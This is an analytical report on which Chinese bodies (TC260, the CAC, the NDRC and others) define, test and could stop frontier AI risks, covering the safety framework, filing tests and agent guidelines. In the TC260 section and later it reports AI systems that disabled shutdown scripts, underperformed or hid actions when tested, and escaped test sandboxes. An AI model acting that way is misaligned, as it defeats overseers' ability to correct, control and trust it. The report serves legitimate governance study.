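The drafters will also have to decide when a regulator should step in. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for "trigger-based regulation", which a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan describes as letting innovation proceed and intervening quickly once concrete risks emerge. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, has also recommended it. With a catastrophic risk, the first concrete sign could be the catastrophe itself, so the trigger would need to be something earlier, such as a test result showing that a model can carry out a serious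 attack. Someone would have to be responsible for running the test and for acting on the result.

Local laws offer limited help with these choices. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, presents local AI legislation as a way to work out more forward-looking national rules on AI safety. Cities and provinces can try out sandboxes or liability rules, but they cannot divide powers among national ministries.

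### The gap between expertise and authority

Whichever arrangement the drafters choose, the responsible body will need people who can tell whether an AI system is dangerous. The Asia Society argues that neither China nor the United States has managed to combine this expertise with authority. The organisations that know most about testing models often have no regulatory or political authority, while those with authority lack the specialised skill. It attributes this to governments dividing their work by field, when the same frontier model can affect cybersecurity, biology, the military and the economy at once.

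A Chinese institute or laboratory may be able to test a model, but it cannot decide what counts as a threat to national security or order a company to act. The NDRC can influence policy, but it has no known team for testing frontier models. The foreign ministry can discuss the risk abroad, but it cannot direct the agencies that would have to deal with it at home. A warning would therefore have to pass through several organisations before anyone could act on it, and each might understand it differently or have reasons to delay.

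The gap is probably narrower for cyberattacks than for other risks. The Ministry of State Security takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities, and the CAC has its own technical bodies. An agency also does not need to employ every expert itself if it can obtain a competent test and is willing to act on the result. The Asia Society's argument is stronger for biological weapons and loss of control, where no Chinese body is publicly known to have both the skill to test a frontier model and the power to stop it.

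The overlap may be deliberate. The Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design" and argues that Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders instead of putting all of AI under one chain of command. Overlap lets a leader hear from more than one agency and prevent any of them from becoming too powerful. The NDRC's rise after 2022, as a counterweight to the CAC, fits this explanation. But checks of this kind are better at softening a bad rule than at producing a fast decision, which would be a problem if a model had to come off the market within hours.

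Unclear responsibility is normal in Chinese policymaking, and the system can still produce results. The CAC had only a small role in AI in 2017, yet within about five years it had issued major rules on algorithms and set up a mandatory register. A lead agency can therefore emerge without a law that creates one. But recommendation algorithms already reached hundreds of millions of people, and the leadership could see that they threatened its control of information. The government may not have the same chance to learn from experience with catastrophic risks.

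The Asia Society compares China with the United States at length, and the comparison is fair. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for evaluating the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Participation is voluntary, and companies that take part give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation cannot block a release, and in April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. China is arguably ahead in one respect, because its filing system is compulsory for public services.

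Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting, so some evaluators have access to the relevant secrets. No Chinese equivalent is publicly known. According to the Asia Society, Chinese testing institutions do not appear to have built comparable ties with cybersecurity and biosecurity experts, or with the police channels that would let them test models under classified conditions.

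## Who defines the risks: the cybersecurity standards committee TC260

TC260 maintains the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier AI risks. The list covers weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, and the committee has revised it every September since publishing it in 2024. TC260 cannot order anyone to act on the list, so it matters mainly because regulators and drafters turn parts of it into standards and occasionally binding rules.

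### What TC260 is and who writes for it

TC260's full name is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). SAC manages national standards and has many such committees, each for one technical field. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and places it under the CAC. In effect, TC260 answers to both agencies, since SAC gives its national standards their formal status and the CAC guides what it writes about AI.

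TC260 is mostly a place where experts from other organisations meet to draft standards. It divides the drafting among working groups, and WG9 handles AI. Institutes and companies that take part can shape a technical requirement well before a regulator decides whether to enforce it.

The credits for the Framework have changed from year to year. TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, and version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. The CAC's announcement of version 2.0, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, called it a "technical document" of TC260 and credited CNCERT with organising the specialist institutions, research institutes and companies that wrote it. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgments in version 2.0 include leading laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei.

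TC260 organised version 3.0 itself, and Xinhua names two drafters, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre. Nobody has explained publicly why CNCERT lost its prominent place. The CAC may simply have divided the work differently, since CNCERT was still helping to draft TC260's guidance in January 2026.

A much wider group wrote that guidance. *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI from TC260's secretariat, lists MIIT's China Electronics Standardization Institute first. The other drafters include technical bodies from the broadcasting, transport, health, education and emergency management systems, two state banks, the Shanghai AI Innovation Center, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. The CAC's circle may define the risks, but people from across the government help turn the definitions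 into instructions. Their participation doesn't commit their ministries to anything, though it should make the instructions easier to accept.

### How the list of risks has changed

Each version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* sorts risks into groups, pairs them with technical countermeasures, and adds policy measures and advice for developers and users. Version 1.0 (2024) had one group for risks inherent in the technology and another for risks from its use. Version 2.0 added a third for wider effects on society and the environment, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

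The table compares the versions on the points most relevant to frontier AI. The middle column lists only the changes reported in outside accounts and later TC260 documents.

| Risk | Version 1.0 (2024) | Changes reported in version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future ethical risk: AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control | A principle on preventing loss of control; "circuit breakers" for extreme situations | The principle now follows Xi's July 2026 speech; resistance to human control also appears as a model flaw |
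| Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge | AI could help non-experts design, make, obtain and use such weapons | More detail on weapons knowledge in training data and retrieval tools | Cited by the foreign ministry when a reporter asked about AI-made bioweapons |
| Cyberattack | People attack more cheaply and efficiently; AI finds and exploits flaws automatically | None reported | An agent may also start an attack on its own |
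| Self-improvement | Not on the list | None reported | The preface calls for vigilance about recursive self-improvement |
| Deception of evaluators | Not on the list | None reported | Models may mislead testers and hide their abilities |
| Agents | Not on the list | A definition of "agent" | A separate group of risks and a long appendix |
| Open models | Flaws in a foundation model spread to models built on it | Criminals could train "malicious models" from open ones | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |

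TC260's treatment of loss of control has changed most. In 2024, TC260 put it last in its list of risks, after discrimination and changes to the social order, and described it as a possible future risk. In 2026, TC260 put much of the same behaviour near the beginning, among ordinary model flaws such as hallucination. It said that, to finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards or refuse a user's instructions.

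A text box gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. In another case, models trying to improve their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and into real external systems. The box does not name a company, but the description closely matches OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July.

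The new classification matters in practice because developers can test for a model flaw and try to fix it, but can do little about a distant ethical risk. However, the behaviours given as examples also make testing less reliable. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a good result may be weak evidence of how it will behave in use. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. This is a serious problem because the officials with legal power depend on other people's test results.

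Version 1.0 covered cyberattacks in which people use AI as a tool. Version 3.0 adds that an agent with a legitimate task could overstep its rules, form an intention to attack and carry the attack out. In the worst case, this would cause a large incident without warning. TC260 also expects defences based on fixed rules and known samples to fail structurally as attacks become more adaptive. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, had published a similar warning about automated attacks the day before. The CAC's circle and the intelligence service agree more clearly on cyberattacks than on any other frontier risk.

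TC260's descriptions of weapons risks have improved more than its remedies. China Daily reported that Version 2.0 said models learn from very broad datasets, which may contain basic knowledge relevant to nuclear and similar weapons. Sheehan and Singer add that it covered extremists obtaining such knowledge through retrieval, a model's ability to look up outside documents while answering. One of the proposed countermeasures was to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, which TC260 had already recommended in 2024. The measure is sensible, but much of the relevant biology and chemistry is ordinary science, and filtering the training data does not control what a model can look up later.

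Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They found its countermeasure, better assessment of inherited security flaws, unsatisfying. In version 3.0, TC260 also criticises closed models, because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. But a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in an open-weight model cannot recall or repair the copies already in circulation. Checks before release are therefore much more important for these models, especially in China, where developers publish so many of them.

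Version 3.0 apparently goes beyond a warning and sets out prohibited behaviour when downloading and using open models, according to the interviewer in a state television interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). These "red lines" have no more legal force than the rest of the document.

TC260 added more new material on AI agents than on any other topic. It divides their risks into four kinds: misuse of identity and permissions, errors in reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. It groups the risks of robots and other physical systems separately. The appendix on managing agent risks takes up 14 pages of the English text, twice as many as the other two appendices together. In the same interview, as published by 杭州网 in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law explained the emphasis by saying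 that what agents do in virtual space can now affect the physical world.

### Loss of control and catastrophic risk in version 3.0

The principle on "preventing loss of control" (防范失控) dates from version 2.0. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said in an official commentary in 2025 that the principle was meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival, according to China Daily. Hong considered the attention to extreme risks one of that version's most important changes.

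In 2026, TC260 rewrote the principle to match Xi's Shanghai speech of two months earlier, with the same four measures for keeping AI under human control. Earlier, it was the leaders who had borrowed the experts' language. Matching the speech makes it politically safer for officials and researchers to work on the subject, but the principle does not name an agency to carry out the measures.

Version 1.0 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The corresponding passage in version 3.0 also includes risks to "human survival and development".

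A single clause in the introduction to the principles commits to "actively study" consensus rules for dealing with catastrophic risks, but not to adopt them. The Chinese sentence has no subject, so it is unclear who should study the rules. The clause also doesn't define "catastrophic", set a deadline, or specify whether the consensus should be among Chinese experts or among countries. Still, version 1.0 had no such commitment, and researchers who want money or permission to work on catastrophic risk can now cite an official document.

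Chapter 4 of version 3.0 covers policy measures, under headings such as "top-level design", governance capacity, regulatory sandboxes and safety management. CNR's summary of responsibilities names only broad groups. Government departments should improve the rules, standards, monitoring and assessment. Companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. An official of a cybersecurity industry alliance told CNR that such bodies could collect case studies and pass on incident notices.

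TC260 is a technical committee and cannot give orders to ministries, so it would be surprising if it had gone much further than this. A document that made MIIT responsible for loss-of-control risks, for example, would probably need approval from well above the CAC. The lack of named agencies in these accounts is therefore weak evidence about what the leadership intends, though it does mean that no ministry can cite them as proof that it is responsible.

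### How the risk grading works

Version 2.0 introduced a method for sorting risks into five grades based on three factors: the setting where people use a system, its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. SESEC translates the grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors. Sheehan and Singer found the method "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and noted that TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it.

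The following steps apply the Framework's factors and the procedure in the secretariat's draft guide to an imaginary agent that finds and repairs software flaws for hospitals and electricity companies. Another assessor could reasonably choose different grades.

1. Identify the risks. The agent might exceed its permissions, obey malicious instructions hidden in a file, or turn a flaw it has found into an attack.
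2. Consider the setting. A faulty repair could stop medical equipment or cut off power, so the setting points to a high grade. The same agent on a game company's test server would pose much less risk.
3. Consider the level of intelligence. The agent plans a series of actions, uses tools and installs repairs without waiting for approval. This also raises the grade. If it only drafted repairs for an engineer to check, the grade could be lower.
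4. Consider the scale. Suppose 300 hospitals and several provincial grids use the agent. One error could then affect them all, which would not be true of an agent in a single clinic.
5. Combine the factors. All three point upwards, so "major", the fourth of the five grades, would be reasonable. An assessor might choose "extremely serious" if the agent controlled the national grid.
6. Check the organisations involved. Under the draft guide, everyone who builds, deploys or runs the system needs a safety capability rating at least as high as the system's grade. A developer rated at the third level would have to improve, or the customer would have to find another.
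7. Plan the safeguards. The guide recommends one-click human takeover, a return to an earlier version and emergency shutdown, along with a named person who has primary responsibility for safety.
8. Test again when things change. After a major incident, or a marked change in setting, intelligence or scale, the organisation should repeat its safety tests. If the safeguards no longer work, it should go back to the planning stage.

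Organisations would mostly assess themselves. The guide is for organisations that use AI, although regulators and outside testers can also refer to it. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described to CNR a three-part approach in which companies assess themselves, third parties run checks, and regulators carry out reviews and spot checks.

The method works well for deciding how carefully a hospital should treat an AI product. It is less suited to frontier models, because two of its three factors describe how people use a system. A newly trained model has no users or setting yet, but it may already be able to help with a cyberattack or escape its test environment. The third factor, the level of intelligence, reflects some of that danger, but a less intelligent model might be more dangerous in biology than a highly intelligent one.

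Scale can also be a misleading measure of risk. A chatbot that millions of people use for homework has a larger scale than a biology model with 50 users, but one malicious user of the biology model could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A method for assessing frontier risk would need to start with the model's capabilities, such as whether it can guide a novice through the difficult steps in making a pathogen. The grading system allows such tests, but its three factors do not require them.

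### From guidance to a binding rule

The Framework is only guidance, so ignoring it breaks no law. But in the interview on 杭州网, Wen called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Wen also thought that following it would earn companies the trust of customers. A company that ignores it may have a harder time if an official later asks why its safeguards are so far below the published advice.

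Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, called version 1.0 a governance "toolbox" and argued in 2025 that the CAC was using the annual updates to keep its influence without rushing out more binding law. This seems right. The updates let the CAC tell industry, with little effort, what it is worried about and see how companies respond before deciding on a rule.

The labelling of AI-generated content is the clearest example of a risk in the Framework that now has binding rules:

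- In September 2024, TC260 listed the risk that people cannot tell AI-generated content from real content, and recommended that companies label what their systems produce.
- In January 2025, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the Framework, according to Sheehan and Singer.
- In March 2025, the CAC and three other government bodies issued measures that require labels. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out how to apply them. Both took effect that September.

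The advice became binding at the last of these steps, when government bodies with rule-making powers issued the measures and the state made the standard mandatory. The numbers of mandatory national standards begin with "GB", and those of recommended ones with "GB/T". Under the draft guide, operators should "satisfy" (满足) the labelling measures and standard, but only "refer to" (参考) the recommended standards. Of the five AI standards from 2025 in the guide's reference list, only the one on labelling is mandatory.

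The example shows that the path exists and can be short. It is weaker evidence of TC260's own influence, because Chinese rules on deepfakes already required some labels before the Framework existed. The CAC probably wanted stricter labelling anyway, and the Framework recorded a plan already under way. Labelling also serves the CAC's long-standing interest in controlling information, so a risk further from that interest might not move as quickly.

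TC260's work on human control over AI has not gone as far. Version 2.0 recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Four months later, the secretariat's draft guide included one-click takeover and emergency shutdown, and added that systems in physical contact with people should have a manual way to switch them off. The draft guide was more specific but still only advisory, as practice guides rank below national standards and this one had been released for public comment.

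A body other than TC260 would have to make the requirement binding. The state could put it in a mandatory standard, a ministry could write it into a rule for its own sector, or the planned AI law could refer to it. A recommended standard can also acquire force in practice, as with the safety tests that the CAC expects before a company files a generative AI service.

TC260 is also turning the grading method into a national standard. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard on classifying and grading AI applications. This speed supports Sheehan and Singer's expectation that China will turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States has with its voluntary AI risk framework. However, in January 2026 the draft guide still referred to the grading standard without a number, which suggests that the standard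 was unfinished. Industry groups can also write standards for their members, which may later become industry-wide or national standards.

### Whether TC260 is the official home of frontier risk

There is a good case that TC260 defines the risks of frontier AI in China. It is the only Chinese body known to cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the deception of evaluators in one official, regularly updated document. It can call on experts from the government, laboratories and companies, and the CAC connects it to Cai Qi and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Its lists also have some influence on what companies later have to do.

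Other parts of the government have begun to rely on the Framework too. On 15 September 2026, the day after version 3.0 came out, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assesses the risk that people will use AI to make biological weapons. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, pointed to the new Framework and its suggestions, as reported in Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026). Guo attributed the Framework only to "relevant Chinese departments" and gave no assessment of the risk. The ministry therefore relied on TC260's document when it needed an official Chinese position on a catastrophic risk, though this does not show that it helped write the Framework or agrees with every part of it.

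Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of the Framework was mainly for a domestic audience, even though all three versions have official English texts and the first was supposed to carry out China's proposals on global AI governance. TC260 had released version 2.0 during a Chinese cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the earlier version had already led to Chinese standards. The same reasoning applies to version 3.0, which TC260 released at the opening of the 2026 cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

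A better objection is that listing a risk does not show how much priority it has. Version 2.0 covered nearly 30 risks, and Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the main concern behind the binding rules. A company with limited time will work first on the risks for which the CAC might punish it.

TC260 has a mandate to write standards and advice, but no legal power over companies. It has considerable technical expertise, though most of it belongs to the organisations that send it experts. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC centre that helped draft version 3.0, told CNR that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. If China still lacks those tests, it is unlikely to test routinely for subtler dangers such as hidden abilities. TC260 also has no known right to examine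 unreleased models. Alibaba and Huawei can share what they know with the committee, but it cannot make them do so.

TC260 is therefore the right body to approach about how China defines a frontier risk, or about a draft technical requirement. Someone with evidence that a particular model is dangerous would need to approach the CAC or another body with enforcement powers. The committee would become considerably more important if the AI law attached legal duties to the five risk grades. The people who draft the grading standard would then largely decide which companies faced the strictest rules, though they still could not inspect a model themselves.

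## Who can approve, restrict or stop a model: the Cyberspace Administration

The CAC can stop a company from offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public and can order it to suspend one that is already running. It built these powers mainly to control online content, and most of them apply only once a company offers a model to the public in China.

### The rules and the orders they allow

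Most of the CAC's authority over AI comes from four departmental rules. MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security co-signed all four, so the CAC leads on each but shares enforcement with both. Since January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has also included an article on AI.

| Subject and start date | Other issuers | What the CAC may do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | MIIT, police ministry, market regulator | Keep a register of algorithms; order corrections; suspend updates to a service; fine a company up to 100,000 yuan |
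| Synthetic media, January 2023 | MIIT, police ministry | Suspend updates, new accounts or other services if it finds a relatively large information security risk |
| Generative AI, August 2023 | NDRC, MIIT, MOST, and the police, education and broadcasting authorities | Demand a safety assessment; make a company explain its training data and algorithms; order corrections; suspend a service; have foreign services blocked |
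| Labels on AI content, September 2025 | MIIT, police ministry, broadcasting authority | Require visible and hidden labels; punish breaches under other laws and rules |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | None, because it is a law | Nothing under the article itself |

The synthetic media rule would probably be the most useful in an emergency, because it lets the CAC suspend a service over an "information security" risk without first showing that the company broke a rule. The definition of synthetic media includes text from question-and-answer systems, so the power extends to chatbots. But "information security" normally refers to harmful content and data, and nobody has reported the CAC using the phrase against a model with a dangerous scientific or hacking ability.

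The fines in these rules are trivial for a large developer, since 100,000 yuan is about US$14,000. Chinese law allows departmental rules to set only modest fines. Suspension is a much more serious threat to a company with millions of users.

The Cybersecurity Law has heavier penalties. Since the amendments took effect, it has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan for failing to protect networks or to stop prohibited information, when the consequences are especially serious. The new AI article creates no offence. A company that trained a model capable of planning a serious cyberattack would not obviously have broken the law until someone used the model or its security failed.

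### How a company files a service

A company has to file if its service has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. The CAC and the police used the same test in 2018 for forums, live streaming and other services through which people spread opinions or organise. A chatbot open to anyone normally meets the test. The model's capability makes no difference, so a hospital's question-answering service and one of the world's strongest models go through the same procedure. A company that licenses a powerful biology model to a few laboratories might not have to file.

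The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) describes two routes. A company that offers its own model completes a filing (备案) with the national CAC. A company whose product simply calls a model that someone else has filed needs only a registration (登记) with the local cyberspace office. Both kinds of company apply through the local office.

For a full filing, the company usually submits:

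- an application form and a safety self-assessment report;
- its user agreement;
- the rules its staff followed when labelling training data;
- its list of blocked keywords;
- the questions it used to test the model.

The company also gives officials access to the model, for example through test accounts. The provincial office checks the documents and tries the model, then sends the case to the national CAC for another review.

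The officials' own tests appear to be mostly about politics. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that they were asking models batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and Xi. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that a CAC team came to its office for the audit. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation, asked its competitors what to change, and passed on the second attempt after a process that took months.

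The generative AI measures set no deadline for this review. Many providers also have to go through the separate register of algorithms, which has a deadline of 30 working days once the documents are complete. A new model will probably take several months, though a company that has filed before may well be faster.

A company that fails gets no filing number and should not open its service to the public. It can correct the problems and apply again. The generative AI measures don't provide for a formal refusal, a waiting period or a special appeal. In practice the procedure works much like a licence, and the Asia Society calls it "the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services", but it is legally a filing because a departmental rule cannot create a new licence.

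The CAC's pre-launch check has a thin legal basis for such an important control. The measures require providers to carry out a safety assessment and register their algorithms, but the algorithm rule allows registration up to ten working days after launch. The CAC developed the stricter pre-launch check largely through administrative practice. It can therefore change its requirements without amending the measures, but outsiders can't easily find out exactly what it required for a particular model.

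By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications or functions. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings rose from 48 in January and February 2026 to 133 in September and October. Three of the latest 133 run on mobile phones, and one offers human-like interaction. After launch, a product must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

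The national CAC averages more than two completed filings a day, so it can hardly give each model the weeks of expert testing that a serious search for dangerous abilities would take. It may examine the strongest models more closely, since only a small fraction of the 1,245 services could be near the frontier, but no public rule requires this.

### What the filing tests measure

The test requirements are in GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard from TC260 that took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of others' rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

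| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
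| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The company can do all this itself or hire an outside tester. It must also have a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. The test in the last row of the table is meant to prevent a model from passing by refusing every question. It includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't avoid political problems by making the model refuse to discuss China.

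The training data checks would do little to remove weapons knowledge. They could catch prohibited content such as a bomb recipe or a terrorist manual, but not the ordinary science that a model would also need. The keyword list has the same weakness, because someone can ask about a dangerous laboratory technique in ordinary scientific words.

The question tests could include weapons, since terrorism is among the 31 risks, but the pass rates suit less severe harms. A model can pass despite giving 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 or answering 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. A regulator might tolerate that error rate for insults or bad financial advice, but one complete answer about making a nerve agent could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The tests also don't measure what information a user could get by bypassing the model's refusals.

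Asking a model questions is an even poorer way to measure its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A tester needs to give the model tools and a target network, then see how far it gets. The standard doesn't require this. Some of its security provisions cover attacks on the AI service rather than attacks by it.

Loss of control is the risk furthest from what the filing tests measure. A tester looking for it would put an agent in a simulated workplace and watch whether it disables monitoring, copies itself or behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested. The checks in the table would not reveal such behaviour, except perhaps by accident.

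In its technical document of February 2024, on which the standard is based, TC260 told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. But it attached no questions or pass rates to any of these risks, and companies preparing a filing naturally work on the items that have them.

Developers publish too few safety results to fill this gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and could match a published safety result to only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. For nine of those 31, the result was available at or before launch. The companies may have tested many more models in private. Filing produces a self-assessment for every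 service, but the CAC publishes only the fact that a service has passed, so outsiders cannot check whether any self-assessment covers a catastrophic risk.

### Which models escape filing

The generative AI measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A company can therefore spend months training a frontier model, testing it and using it to write its own software without filing, and these may be some of the riskiest months. In July, OpenAI's escaped agent caused harm before any ordinary customer was involved, and the Chinese filing system would not have applied to a similar accident in a Chinese laboratory.

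Research models have the same exemption. A university that trains a model on pathogen data and shares it with a few colleagues does not have to file under the measures, though MIIT's new ethics reviews might apply. The measures also do not cover services offered only to foreign users.

Most large Chinese developers of open-weight models also run a public chatbot, so they file a service based on the model. The filing process tests that service with its keyword filters and safeguards in place, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters and train away its refusals. A company that published weights but offered no service in China could argue that it did not have to file at all.

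The Straits Times reported that in August 2026, for example, Kimi K3, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around a sandbox in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. It was a foreign institute that revealed this behaviour in a leading Chinese model. Chinese officials may have already known about it, but they have published nothing to suggest that they did.

The government has started to control open releases for another reason. In July 2026, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the best Chinese models, to protect national security and keep control of advanced technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and agents. ChinaTechNews'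 *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing a social media account affiliated with state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax then completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

This could become the first real check on open weights, but the CAC may not run it, because the Ministry of Commerce normally handles export controls. The proposed controls don't cover foreign access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. That exception fits a concern about losing technology to rivals better than a concern about misuse, since a foreign criminal can do a great deal with an online service. Officials deciding whether China should share a model could still ask for evidence about its dangerous abilities, but nothing public so far indicates that the registration requires any.

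### The May 2026 document on AI agents

On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued non-binding guidelines on AI agents. The Chinese title calls the document "implementation opinions" (实施意见), which do not bind companies, and the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains no start date or penalties. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times calls the document guidelines, as does the government's own English-language announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Some legal summaries wrongly describe it as enforceable from 15 July 2026.

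In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official answering reporters' questions likewise presented the document as a step in carrying out the State Council's "AI+" plan. Asked what would come next, the official promised supporting policies, coordination and monitoring, and did not mention inspections or fines. The July date may come from confusion with the interim measures on human-like interactive services, which cover products such as companion chatbots. Those measures are binding, and regulators were also putting them into effect in 2026.

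The opinions still indicate which duties the three agencies may later impose. They divide decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone. Under the opinions, users should always keep the final say. The agencies also want better tools for detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper behaviour, and they list loss of operational control as a security risk, along with poisoned data and software flaws.

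Item 11 gives the most detail on who would regulate agents. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the sector's own regulator should decide where agents are allowed, and may use filing, testing and product recalls. A recall power would be new to Chinese AI regulation and could be valuable, but regulators may use these tools only in accordance with existing laws, rules and standards. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the agencies would rely mainly on companies' own assessments, reporting and industry self-regulation.

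Like TC260's risk grades, this division depends more on where an agent is used than on what it can do. A simple appointment-booking agent in a hospital could face much stricter checks than a coding assistant in an ordinary office, which would probably go into the lightly regulated group. Yet agents that can write and repair complex software are also among the most likely to be able to break into other people's systems.

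Geopolitechs says the document does not focus on catastrophic risk, and reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears about runaway agents exaggerated. They argue that people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, and can shut it down. This argument is reasonable for a well-run system whose operators notice trouble early. It is weaker when the agent can get around the limits, as Kimi K3 and OpenAI's agent both did with their test environments.

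Six months later, there was little sign of enforcement. A Xinhua report of November 2026 on the spread of agents describes the opinions in terms of the 19 uses they recommend, and mentions seven new national standards on how agents connect to each other. Beijing's city government issued ten measures on agents in October, but promised only to "explore" supervision by grade and category, according to Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更"能干"* (2026). If any place had a working system by then, it would probably be Beijing, which had 259 filed models, about a fifth of the national total.

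### What regulators punish

Enforcement intensified in 2026, which China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. The clearest figures come from Beijing, where the local cyberspace office took part in a national campaign against the misuse of AI applications. By mid-October it had acted against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps and removed 92,800 pieces of content, according to Science and Technology Daily. Accounts outnumbered apps by about 40 to one, so most of the work evidently concerned what people posted rather than the models behind it.

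A similar national campaign in 2025 focused more on products. The CAC reported that in the first phase it acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and websites. Its targets included services that had skipped filing, tools that removed clothing from photographs, fake voices and faces made without consent, and content without the required labels. The campaign shows that regulators can find and remove many products quickly. They can probably do the same with any public service they decide is too dangerous.

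No published case from 2026 involves a regulator punishing a company because its model could help make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape control. Officials may not have looked for such abilities, or they may have dealt with a case privately, which is plausible given how little the authorities disclose about sensitive matters. But companies also learn what to worry about from punishments, and a compliance manager who follows the published cases would spend the budget on labels, prohibited content and filing.

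### Does the CAC own frontier safety in practice?

The CAC writes the binding rules and has the legal power to stop a public service, and its local offices can enforce such an order. It also sees models before release, which no other civilian regulator routinely does. Sheehan considers it the best counterpart for American officials who want to discuss mandatory testing and standards for frontier models, but thinks it is unlikely to lead the whole delegation.

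The CAC's direct access to Cai Qi is just as important. The Asia Society expects the agency's threat assessments to reach top leaders quickly, so if a filing test revealed something alarming, the CAC could both act immediately and ask for political backing.

The CAC could also extend its work to catastrophic risks without waiting for the AI law. TC260 could add tests for weapons knowledge, hacking and loss of control to the filing standard, and the CAC could then expect the strongest models to pass them. The hardest part would be deciding which models need the extra tests, since testing all 1,245 services this way would be wasteful and probably impossible.

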